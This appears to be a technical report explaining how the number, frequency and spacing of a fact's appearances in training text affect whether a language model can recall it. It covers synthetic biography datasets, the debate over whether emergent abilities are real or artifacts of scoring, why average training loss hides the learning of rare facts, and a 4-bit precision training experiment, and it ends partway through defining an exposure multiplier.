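# How training data exposure shapes factual recall in language models, and what training loss does not show

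## What counts as a fact, an exposure and recall

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Once trained, it can also answer factual questions, such as what the capital of France is or which city Dante was born in. It learns these facts from its training text, which repeats some of them many times and states others only once. Researchers study how often, how regularly and in how many wordings a fact must appear in the text before the model can supply it, and what changes inside the network when that happens.

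Training loss, the usual measure of training progress, is a poor guide to which facts a model can recall. Two training runs can end with nearly the same loss and produce models that recall different facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained the same network on the same data with 16-bit and with 4-bit arithmetic. The final losses differed by half a percent, but the 4-bit model needed about a third more exposures to a fact to learn it. The explanation depends on what the loss measures, what counts as an exposure to a fact, and what counts as recalling it.

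### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss scores that prediction:

loss = − Σ p(v) log q(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's. Nobody knows the true distribution of language. In practice, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, set out, one puts all of p on the token v* that the text actually contains, and the sum shrinks to a single term:

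loss = − log q(v*)

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the loss at that position is 4.61 nats. The loss falls to 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.11 nats at 0.9.

The pretraining loss is the average of this quantity over all tokens, in either the training text or held-out text. The value-token loss is the same quantity computed only on the tokens that state the object of a fact, here "Paris".

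Training loss is both the objective of training and a measurement that researchers watch, and the two are easily confused. The objective guides learning: at each step the network processes a batch of text, and an optimizer adjusts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. The measurement is a single curve showing the average loss over all the text, including every comma and every "the". Training can therefore teach the model a fact while the average hardly changes.

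Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes one vector per position through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, an attention layer computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern, and uses it to add a weighted mix of information from those positions. Units called heads do this in parallel within each layer. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, and much of the research on factual recall treats them as lookup tables, in which a certain pattern in the residual stream acts as a key and the layer adds a stored value in response. After the last layer, the network converts the residual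 stream into probabilities for the next token. Most of the experiments in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) use a small transformer with eight layers, eight heads per layer, a residual stream 512 numbers wide and about 44 million weights.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Checkpoints let researchers study when a model learned something as well as whether it did. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides about 4,000 checkpoints from twelve models trained on Wikipedia, with records of which people, places and things the text mentioned at every training step.

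### Facts as triples

In this report, a fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses this definition for its 14,000 questions, which were made by inserting subjects into one question template per relation. The definition is still somewhat loose, because a relation can have several correct objects and an object can have several names. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) lists "Florence", "City of Florence" and even "Italy" as valid answers to the question about Dante's birthplace.

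The definition leaves out most of what people ordinarily call knowledge, such as how to boil an egg or why a war began. But it gives us one thing to ask the model for and one thing to look for in its training text.

### Three ways to measure exposure

An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in the text a model trains on. The exposure count is the number of exposures so far, and the exposure frequency is the share of the training text that states the fact. Spacing is the gap between consecutive exposures, usually measured in training steps. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) controlled count and spacing directly in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training from checkpoints of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and in most conditions inserted each invented passage into the data ten times, 100 steps apart.

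In a well-shuffled run of fixed length, a fact's count, frequency and spacing all change together. Lu and Zhang's runs on purely artificial text last about 2,000 steps, so a fact with 256 exposures appears roughly every eight steps and a fact with four exposures roughly every 500. Doubling the count there also doubles the frequency and halves the gap. Training for twice as long on the same mixture doubles the count but leaves frequency and spacing unchanged. An exposure threshold, the point beyond which the model recalls a fact, therefore needs a unit. If the threshold is a count, longer training should be enough to reach it, but longer training may not be enough if the threshold is a critical frequency, a share of the text below which the model does not learn the fact.

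Exposures to a fact are harder to count in web text, where the fact appears in hundreds of wordings. No search finds every wording, so researchers count something easier and hope it tracks the real number of exposures.

One way to estimate exposure to a fact is to count the documents that name both its subject and its object. Kandpal and colleagues did this by running entity linking, software that ties a name in a text to a database entry, over 2.1 terabytes of training data. For a question about Dante whose answer is Florence, they counted every document that mentions both. They then read a sample of 300 matched documents and found that 33 percent contained enough to answer the question, 27 percent contained something relevant, and 40 percent were no use. The count is rough, but it does track something that affects accuracy. When the team deleted all matching documents for a sample of questions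 and retrained a model of 4.8 billion weights, accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many matching documents. It hardly changed on those that had few, since the original model had answered them badly too.

A closer proxy for exposure is how often a fact's subject and object appear in the same training sequence. Training splits long documents into sequences of fixed length, so a subject and object that are far apart in a document may never appear in the same sequence. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted these pairs sequence by sequence across about two trillion tokens. Counting pairs within whole documents gave slightly higher numbers, but a line fitted between the two sets of counts had a slope of 0.94, so the error from using whole documents is small.

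Ignoring the relation between subject and object is a bigger error. A sentence about a politician's visit to a city then counts as an exposure to the politician's birthplace if the politician happens to have been born there. Worse, models can also rely on co-occurrence and ignore the relation. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name appears most often alongside Chicago, though he was not born there. Using observational data and an assumed causal graph, they estimated that such co-occurrences influence the answers of the 32 models they examined. A co-occurrence count may therefore predict correct answers simply because the right object is the one that appears most often near the subject.

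Mentions of a name are hard to match by text search because "Buffalo" may be a city, an animal or a football team, and a page about the team may call it "the Bills" or "the team". Gottesman and colleagues compared plain text search with their own index, which identifies what each mention refers to. As they included more search results per name, the share of correct matches fell to 84 percent for a search on exact official names and to 27 percent for one that ignored capitalization and included nicknames. Their index stayed above 97 percent.

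The easiest stand-in for exposure to obtain is the number of times people have viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses it because counting names in a huge corpus takes a lot of work and gives noisy results, and because the makers of models such as GPT-3 had not released their training text. Page views partly track exposure. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), they correlate at about 0.70 on average with the log probability that 22 models assign to the names. But page views are counted per subject, so a scientist's birthplace and doctoral supervisor get the same number.

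Page views are also a poor proxy for exposure when subjects are obscure. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. The average rank correlation was 0.76 across 2,000 entities, but 0.10 among the least-mentioned ones. Some of that drop is an artefact of selection, because the full set pools the most- and least-mentioned entities and leaves out the middle, which inflates the correlation. Within the most-mentioned group alone, the correlation was 0.41, still four times the figure for rare entities, where thresholds for learning matter most. Gottesman and colleagues tested several indicators against the accuracy of their own one-billion-weight model and found that the number of text chunks naming both subject and answer tracked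 accuracy best, ahead of page views.

### Three ways to measure recall

Recall means producing the correct object when given the subject and the relation. The most sensitive measure is the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, summed over tokens if the answer has several. Chang and colleagues use it because it detects the small effect of a single exposure, long before the model would generate the correct answer.

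Lu and Zhang report a coarser test, whether the model ranks the correct first token above all others. It is quick, and the first token often determines the rest of the answer, but a model could pass while confusing two universities whose names begin with the same word. Exact match requires the whole answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, score their question-and-answer tests this way and accept no synonyms, while *When Not to Trust Language Models* counts any output that contains an accepted answer as correct.

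The choice of measure may hardly matter for comparing two models. When Lu and Zhang rescored their main comparisons by exact match, the ratio of exposures that the two kinds of model needed moved by at most 0.07. But the choice matters a great deal for the shape of a learning curve. As Schaeffer and colleagues explain, if a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly p to the power L. (This treats the tokens as independent, which they are not, but the approximation is good enough for the shape.) Suppose the log probability of the full answer climbs steadily from −6 to 0, one nat at a time. The chance that the model generates that answer then goes from 0.2 percent to 0.7, 1.8, 5, 14, 37 and 100 percent, so halfway through the climb it is still only 5 percent. The jump in exact-match scores is even sharper if the model always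 outputs its top-ranked token, because the right token never appears until it outranks every alternative.

A sudden rise in exact match is not, on its own, evidence of a sudden change in the network, but not every threshold comes from the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, including the probability of the correct choice, and found that performance still improved only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes smooth measures too, pointing out that a model answering 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724 gets only one token wrong even though it is off by 7,000. For factual recall, it is sensible to check the log probability of the answer as well as exact match. If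 the log probability stays flat and then moves, the scoring rule did not create the threshold.

### Knowing a fact and memorising a sentence

A model can complete a sentence that appeared many times in its training data without being able to use the fact the sentence states. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a model that correctly completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but cannot answer when asked which city Lincoln was born in. Zucchet and colleagues make the same distinction, defining knowledge as what a model has stored about its training data independently of the form in which it appeared, and memorisation as tied to particular passages.

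Researchers can tell them apart by changing the wording. Chang and colleagues wrote three kinds of test for their invented passages, such as one about a government of Mars. In the first, the model completes a sentence repeated from the passage. In the second, it must give the same ending after a paraphrase. In the third and hardest, it must supply something that follows only from several sentences of the passage combined.

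A correct answer about a real fact may still be a guess rather than recall. *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that a person's name often reveals their nationality, and that "red" is a reasonable guess for any question about colour. When a model is trained on real text, it is also nearly impossible to be sure that the training data didn't include the test question itself.

### Synthetic biographies

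Allen-Zhu and Li avoided both problems by inventing the people. They generated 100,000 individuals, each with a unique name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and used sentence templates to write a six-sentence biography of each. One sentence is "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Because the researchers write all the text, they know every exposure to each fact.

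The values come from random draws made separately for each attribute, so Anya's university carries no information about her birthplace, and neither does her name. In the original set the city of work is an exception, because it follows from the employer's headquarters. Zucchet and colleagues removed that link and made further changes so that a model could score well only by recalling the person:

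- Every sentence gives the full name and makes clear which attribute is coming before it states the value. Nothing but knowledge of the person is then missing at the moment of prediction.
- Each attribute has 25 templates. For any one person, 20 of them appear in training and five are for testing only, and the split differs from person to person. The model has met the test wording, but never about this person.
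- The templates and the order of the sentences vary with each new biography.

Because the attributes are drawn separately, the loss of a model with no knowledge of individuals can also be calculated exactly. A model that has learned which majors exist, but not who studied which, can do no better than assign equal probability to all 100 majors, which gives a loss of log 100, or 4.6 nats. For a birthplace among 800 cities, the loss is 6.7 nats. The average of these losses over the six attributes is the no-knowledge baseline, and a value-token loss below it means that the model has stored something about individuals.

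Not every study that uses such biographies tests recall with unseen wording. Lu and Zhang prompt their models with one of the five templates per attribute that also appear in training, so some of the recall they measure may be memory of the sentence rather than the fact. More generally, a population built from independent draws lacks the patterns of real text, where facts are correlated, names give clues to nationality, and famous people appear in every kind of document. But it allows a degree of control over exposure that no web corpus does.

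### What a mechanistic explanation adds

A loss-based account relates what a model can recall to the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and how far its loss has fallen. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of the network that produce the recall and predicts the effects of altering them.

Zucchet and colleagues observed that, during one stretch of training, the network gives increasing attention to the person's name when it is about to predict a value. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, so they retrained the network from the same starting weights, replacing its attention patterns with those of a copy that had already finished that stretch. The second run learned faster, as expected if the untrained network had lacked those patterns. The intervention shows that trained attention patterns speed up learning, but the evidence that they do so by carrying the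 name forward to the answer is still mostly observational.

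## What the loss explains about the emergence of abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1 percent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 percent for one with 13 billion, and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

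Model size soon proved to be a poor predictor of ability. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, because it had trained on more text that was also better filtered. In the loss-based account, abilities still emerge at a threshold, but the threshold is a level of pretraining loss rather than a model size.

### A threshold in the pretraining loss

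*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues, states this account most clearly. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to three trillion tokens, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on twelve tasks. These covered six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese: answering trivia questions, choosing the likely continuation of an event, reading comprehension, working out what pronouns refer to, exams and maths word problems. All the models used the same corpus, tokenizer and basic architecture.

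The scores of all three models fell on a single curve for each task when plotted against pretraining loss, but on most tasks they did not when plotted against computing power. The team then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, which had 300 million to 6 billion weights and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their scores largely fell on the same curves. In this set-up, a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly score about the same when their losses match.

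On eight of the tasks, scores climbed steadily from the start. On the other four, the two exams and the two sets of maths problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold was about the same in both languages and for both multiple-choice questions and freely written answers.

Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. If guessing counts as a score of zero, then

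score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. The older thresholds in model size follow from this one. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss falls with the number of weights N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

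N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

More training text lowers the loss at every size, so a smaller model can then reach η.

The one known exception is the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which scored below smaller models with the same loss, but only in the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues read losses and scores for four LLaMA models off published plots, and most of the points fell on a shared curve. They suspect that smoothing in the plots produced the outliers, but they had no checkpoints to test this.

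Of the twelve tasks, the trivia questions are the closest to factual recall, and they are among the eight with no threshold. The rank correlation between the English trivia score and the loss is −0.996, an almost perfect inverse ordering. But the score is an average over 11,313 questions, so it would climb smoothly even if each answer flipped from wrong to right at a different point in training. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a model learns each fact gradually.

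### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Take a birth date that is five tokens long, and suppose that training raises the probability of each correct token evenly. (As before, this treats the tokens as independent.)

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
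|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one from each row to the next, while exact match barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this effect: with 100 questions, a model in the top row would usually get no answer completely right and would seem to have learned nothing.

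The team checked this on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the team instead counted wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models were above chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92 percent of those reports used one of two scoring rules, either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

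Scoring clearly accounts for many jumps, but it is harder to explain Du and colleagues' exam results this way, because the threshold remained when they used continuous measures. One of these, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. The score began to fall before the loss reached 2.2, but a model can lower its score without using the question at all. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option a quarter averages 0.75. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that the model has learned to spread its probability across the options, and Du and colleagues found no score better than 0.75 until the loss had crossed the threshold. For factual recall, the no-knowledge baseline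 likewise shows how well a model can do without knowing the facts.

According to the survey, Wei and colleagues also found jumps in performance on questions about the periodic table and in translation from French to English, even when answers receive partial credit.

A third position is that the jumps are real but partly due to chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers of different sizes to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models were then tested on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, they split into a group that could add these numbers and a group that could not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could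 easily have seen a sudden jump.

Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-weight model, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, and continued training each copy on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mix, the copies split into two groups. The split also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, so it did not come from the scoring either. The failing copies had not relearned how to answer in multiple-choice format, so the result is evidence about a skill and provides little evidence about knowledge.

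Scores on Du and colleagues' reading-comprehension test rose from the start, even though its multiple-choice format is similar to that of the exams. This is evidence that format does not explain the thresholds they found on the exams. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of the exams, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Recall from the prompt

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for loss thresholds in a much simpler setting, where they could also examine the mechanism. They trained small transformers on sequences of number vectors, each following its own hidden rule. Each training example contained pieces of several sequences, with a label marking the start of each piece. When a label reappeared, the model had to continue that sequence from where it had stopped. The labels were reassigned at random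 in every example, so the model had to find the answer in the prompt, whereas in factual recall the answer has to come from the weights.

The model makes two kinds of prediction when it resumes a sequence. When predicting the first vector after the label, it can identify the sequence only from the label. For later vectors, it can also identify the sequence from the preceding vector.

The larger of the four models learned both kinds of prediction after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes learned each kind at nearly the same loss on held-out data. Predictions of the second vector began to improve in all four models at a loss a little above 0.1, and predictions of the first at about 0.065, except that in one of the tests the model called "tiny" learned to predict the first vector at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. The loss here is a squared error, so these numbers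 cannot be compared with Du and colleagues' 2.2.

This is good support for the loss-based account, from models thousands of times smaller than Du and colleagues' largest. But Daniels and colleagues also found something no loss curve could have shown: two separate circuits produced what looks like one ability, and the one that uses the returning label formed later. When they swapped that label for another sequence's label, predictions of the first vector went wrong and later ones hardly changed. They then stripped a trained model down to the connections each prediction needed. About 200 of some 33,000 connections were enough for the first vector and 40 for the second, and the two sets had none in common.

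### When equal loss means equal ability

Du and colleagues point out that pretraining loss and the loss on an exam answer are different quantities, though they share a formula. Pretraining loss is an average over every document, trillions of tokens in all, while the loss on an exam answer covers a single continuation. It is therefore not obvious that pretraining loss should predict exam scores.

The most likely link between loss and ability is a shared order of learning. If all models trained on the same text learn roughly the same things in the same order, and larger models get through them faster, then the average loss indicates how far along a model is and therefore roughly what it can do. This fits well with Du and colleagues' finding that, for a corpus with four parts English to one part Chinese, the loss over the whole mixture predicted scores in both languages. If the text changes,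 however, the order can change too, and two models can reach the same average loss by learning different things.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which conditions matter. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. A shifted power law fits the relation well:

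L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

Here each E is the lowest loss that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings hardly moved it, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, also made little difference. The law describes losses, and accuracy may not improve as the loss falls. On one hard science benchmark, Mamba's loss fit the law, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

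One of their comparisons comes close to changing exposure counts alone, because removing duplicates from a corpus changes how often particular passages appear but leaves the kinds of text much the same. Models trained on the Pile, a large public corpus, and models trained on a deduplicated version fell on slightly different curves. However, a benchmark average is a crude measure of this effect, which could be far larger for a fact found mainly in duplicated pages.

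Models with nearly the same loss can differ in ability if they were trained on different data mixes. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, continued training English-centred models on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, with and without 20 percent English in the mix. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. When the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 was trained on Basque, the version without English had slightly lower perplexity on held-out Basque text (2.79 versus 2.82) but also lower accuracy on Basque tests (35.2 percent versus 42.5 percent). Across six pairs of models, perplexity was lower with English in three and without English in the other three, while accuracy was higher with English in all six.

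Elhady and colleagues traced the gap to the first few steps of training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training without English almost eliminated the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which the Basque tests relied on. Including English for only the first tenth of training prevented most of the damage. The two models may well have stored similar amounts of knowledge about the Basque Country, but the one trained without English had become much worse at learning the test's task from the prompt, and this did not show up in its loss on Basque text.

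Training on the same data does not guarantee the same ability either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models with the same architecture, size and amount of training text that differ only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In three of the five groups, some models with similar pretraining loss performed differently on later tasks. Some models with lower loss did worse. This seems to conflict with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that optimizer settings, including weight decay, hardly matter. But they measured the models' losses without further training, and plasticity is how well a model adapts to further training, so both results could be right.

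Numerical precision is the least studied condition, but it has the most direct evidence about facts. Lu and Zhang's 4-bit model needed more exposures per fact at nearly the same loss. In most other work on precision, researchers compress models after training. The survey describes experiments in which LLaMA models kept most of their abilities at 4 bits but fell to near-random scores at 2 bits. Compressing the feed-forward layers caused much of the decline. Those experiments did not compare models with equal loss, so they cannot show whether lower precision reduces abilities in ways that loss does not reflect.

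Predicting scores from loss often fails in practice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between scores and loss in only 18. On the others, scores were noisy, stayed flat, jumped or got worse as the loss fell. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On one question-answering test, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training corpora seemed to give better scores at a given loss.

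*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute if the number of training tokens per weight stays fixed. This is consistent with Lourie and colleagues' point that a relation found in one set-up may not hold in another.

Average loss is an imperfect guide to abilities partly because it counts every token equally, though some tokens matter far more than others to a given ability (*Capability Salience Vector*, 2025). To measure what averaging discards, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast a model's benchmark scores from its early scores and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 separate tokens of held-out text. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared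 with 3.56 for the standard method, a curve fitted to average loss, even though the researchers gave that method the true future loss.

That comparison puts average loss at a slight disadvantage, since the standard method was not given the early scores. Hu and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison of three forecasters that were all given those scores. The first also received the separate token probabilities, the second received their average instead, and the third received nothing more. On all ten benchmarks reported individually, the forecaster with separate probabilities had the lowest error. On eight of the ten, the one with the average did worse than the one with no loss information.

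Late in training, average loss may provide little further information about performance on a task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes task-specific measures that continue to improve smoothly at that stage, and uses them to forecast accuracy at 1.4 million training steps from checkpoints in the first 80,000.

### Which facts, and after how many exposures

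The loss-based account explains broad abilities well as long as the training recipe stays fixed, but it explains much less about individual facts.

Average training loss does not show which facts a model knows. Suppose one corpus states one chemist's birthplace a thousand times and another's once, and a second corpus is identical except that the two chemists' names are swapped throughout. If the names are of similar length and equally rare elsewhere, training on either corpus should end at practically the same loss, but each model will probably recall a different chemist's birthplace. Their average loss curves could not distinguish the two models, because rare facts carry almost no weight in the average.

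A loss threshold also does not correspond to a fixed number of exposures to a fact. In Du and colleagues' runs, a large model reached a given loss after fewer tokens than a small one. Both trained on the same data mix, so the large model had fewer exposures to each fact by that point, yet at equal loss the two scored the same on trivia questions. The number of exposures at a loss of 2.0 therefore depends on the size of the model. It also depends on where the fact appeared, because the runs repeated Wikipedia and books several times, while 93 percent of the documents appeared only once.

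A threshold in the loss also does not explain why an ability appears there. The survey describes Du and colleagues' evidence as correlational and suggests that the falling loss and the new ability have a common cause. That seems right, because the optimizer works batch by batch and nothing in the training objective changes at a loss of 2.2. If an ability appears when the average loss passes a certain value, something else must have changed by then to cause it, such as a circuit that has finished forming or a kind of text that has become worth some of the model's limited capacity.

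## Why average loss hides the learning of rare facts

Rare facts barely affect the average loss, because each fact contributes only in proportion to how much of the text states it. The most direct evidence of how much learning the average hides in practice comes from Lu and Zhang's comparison of 4-bit and 16-bit training.

### The weight of one fact

Suppose a text has T tokens and states a fact f in n places. The object of the fact takes up k tokens, and the model's average loss on those tokens is ℓ. The average loss over the whole text is then

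L = (1/T) × [loss on all other tokens + Σ n k ℓ]

where the sum runs over all facts. If the model learns one fact, so that ℓ falls by d nats and nothing else changes, the average falls by n k d / T. Take a fact with ten exposures and a two-token object, in a text of a trillion tokens. Even if the loss on the object falls from 10 nats per token to zero, the average falls by only 0.0000000002 nats.

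The model can still learn the fact because the optimizer works on one batch at a time. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, the size Lu and Zhang use, the object's two tokens make up 1/16,384 of the loss.

Most tokens state no fact. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a language model to mark the facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia and obtained 54.6 million triples, roughly one for every 55 tokens. The true density may be somewhat higher, since the count covers only facts about named things and may merge repeated statements. But an encyclopedia probably states more facts per page than most web text.

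Even in text that consists entirely of biographies, most tokens are filler. A sample biography from Lu and Zhang has 58 tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one. Only 11 of them, including the comma in the birth date, belong to the person's six attributes.

Most value tokens belong to frequent facts. Lu and Zhang divide their invented people into nine equal groups. Each person in the first group gets one exposure, meaning one biography in the text, and the number doubles with each group, reaching 256 in the last. Nine people, one from each group, therefore account for 511 biographies. The table shows each group's share of the value tokens and how much the average value-token loss would rise if that group's loss alone rose by 0.75 nats.

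| Exposures per person | Share of value tokens | Rise in the average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.006 |
| 8 | 1.6% | 0.012 |
| 16 | 3.1% | 0.023 |
| 32 | 6.3% | 0.047 |
| 64 | 12.5% | 0.094 |
| 128 | 25.0% | 0.188 |
| 256 | 50.1% | 0.376 |

The three rarest groups include a third of the people but only 7/511 of the value tokens. If the loss on all three rises by 0.75 nats, which roughly halves the probability of each correct token, the average loss over value tokens rises by about 0.01 nats. The average over all tokens, including template words, rises by about 0.002 nats. Rare facts are also the hardest for models to learn. Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data.

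The example is somewhat extreme because its groups are equal in size. In natural language, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law), so there are far more rare words than common ones. If exposures per person followed the same law, there would be about 256 people with one exposure for each person with 256. Each group would then hold a ninth of the value tokens, and the same rise of 0.75 nats on the three rarest groups would add 0.25 nats to the average.

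Rare tokens can therefore affect the average loss noticeably if together they make up enough of the text. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data, and tracked the training loss for each group. With plain gradient descent, the loss on the rarest tokens hardly fell. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, reduced the loss in every group. The overall loss also differed clearly between the two optimizers, because rare tokens together make up much of the text.

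A rare fact can depend on a common token, such as "Paris" in a sentence about where an obscure chemist was born. However many rare facts the training data contains, average loss does not show which of them a model has learned.

### Many sudden drops, one smooth curve

The average loss can also hide abrupt learning. If the model learns each fact suddenly, but different facts at different times, the average over many facts can still change smoothly.

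Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found this pattern in ordinary pretraining. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual tokens of held-out text at successive checkpoints. The typical token stayed near one level of loss, dropped over a fairly short stretch of training, and then stayed near a lower level. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token:

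ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and t is the training step. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness and τ is the step at its centre. When the team lined up the drops by their centres, the shapes were nearly the same across kinds of text, although drops in English knowledge text were somewhat more gradual than most. The tokens differed mainly in τ. Loss dropped early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and this spread of timings was enough to reproduce the smooth decline in average loss. Rarer tokens tended to have later drops.

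The fit assumes one main drop per token, so it cannot prove that learning is stepwise. The tokens are also of every kind, with no record of which ones state facts. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) reports a more mixed pattern across model sizes, in which the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at a particular size while the loss on others declined gradually as models grew. Both results are consistent with sharp thresholds for individual facts, but neither shows that every fact has one.

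### The 4-bit experiment

Lu and Zhang studied numerical precision and directly measured how far recall can change without much change in the loss. Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, which run faster in lower-precision number formats. BF16, the usual format, uses 16 bits per number. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses 4 bits, enough for only 15 distinct values, and every block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor. Developers usually judge such formats by the loss. For instance, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares 4-bit recipes by how much their training loss exceeds BF16's, in runs of up to a trillion tokens.

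The experiments use three sizes of transformer, labelled 12M, 40M and 100M after their approximate numbers of weights, and most use the 40M model. Each exposure is a freshly written biography with its sentences in random order. In the synthetic runs, the model trains only on these biographies. In the web-text runs, Lu and Zhang scattered biographies of 20,000 people through educational web pages, where they made up 72 million of about a billion tokens. Both kinds of run use the nine exposure groups described above, with recall tested on 200 people per group.

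To express the difference as one number, Lu and Zhang define an exposure multiplier. They plot each model's recall against x, the base-2 logarithm of the exposure count, and read off where the two curves reach the same level of recall. At a recall level r, the horizontal gap is

Δ(r) = x₄(r) − x₁₆(r)

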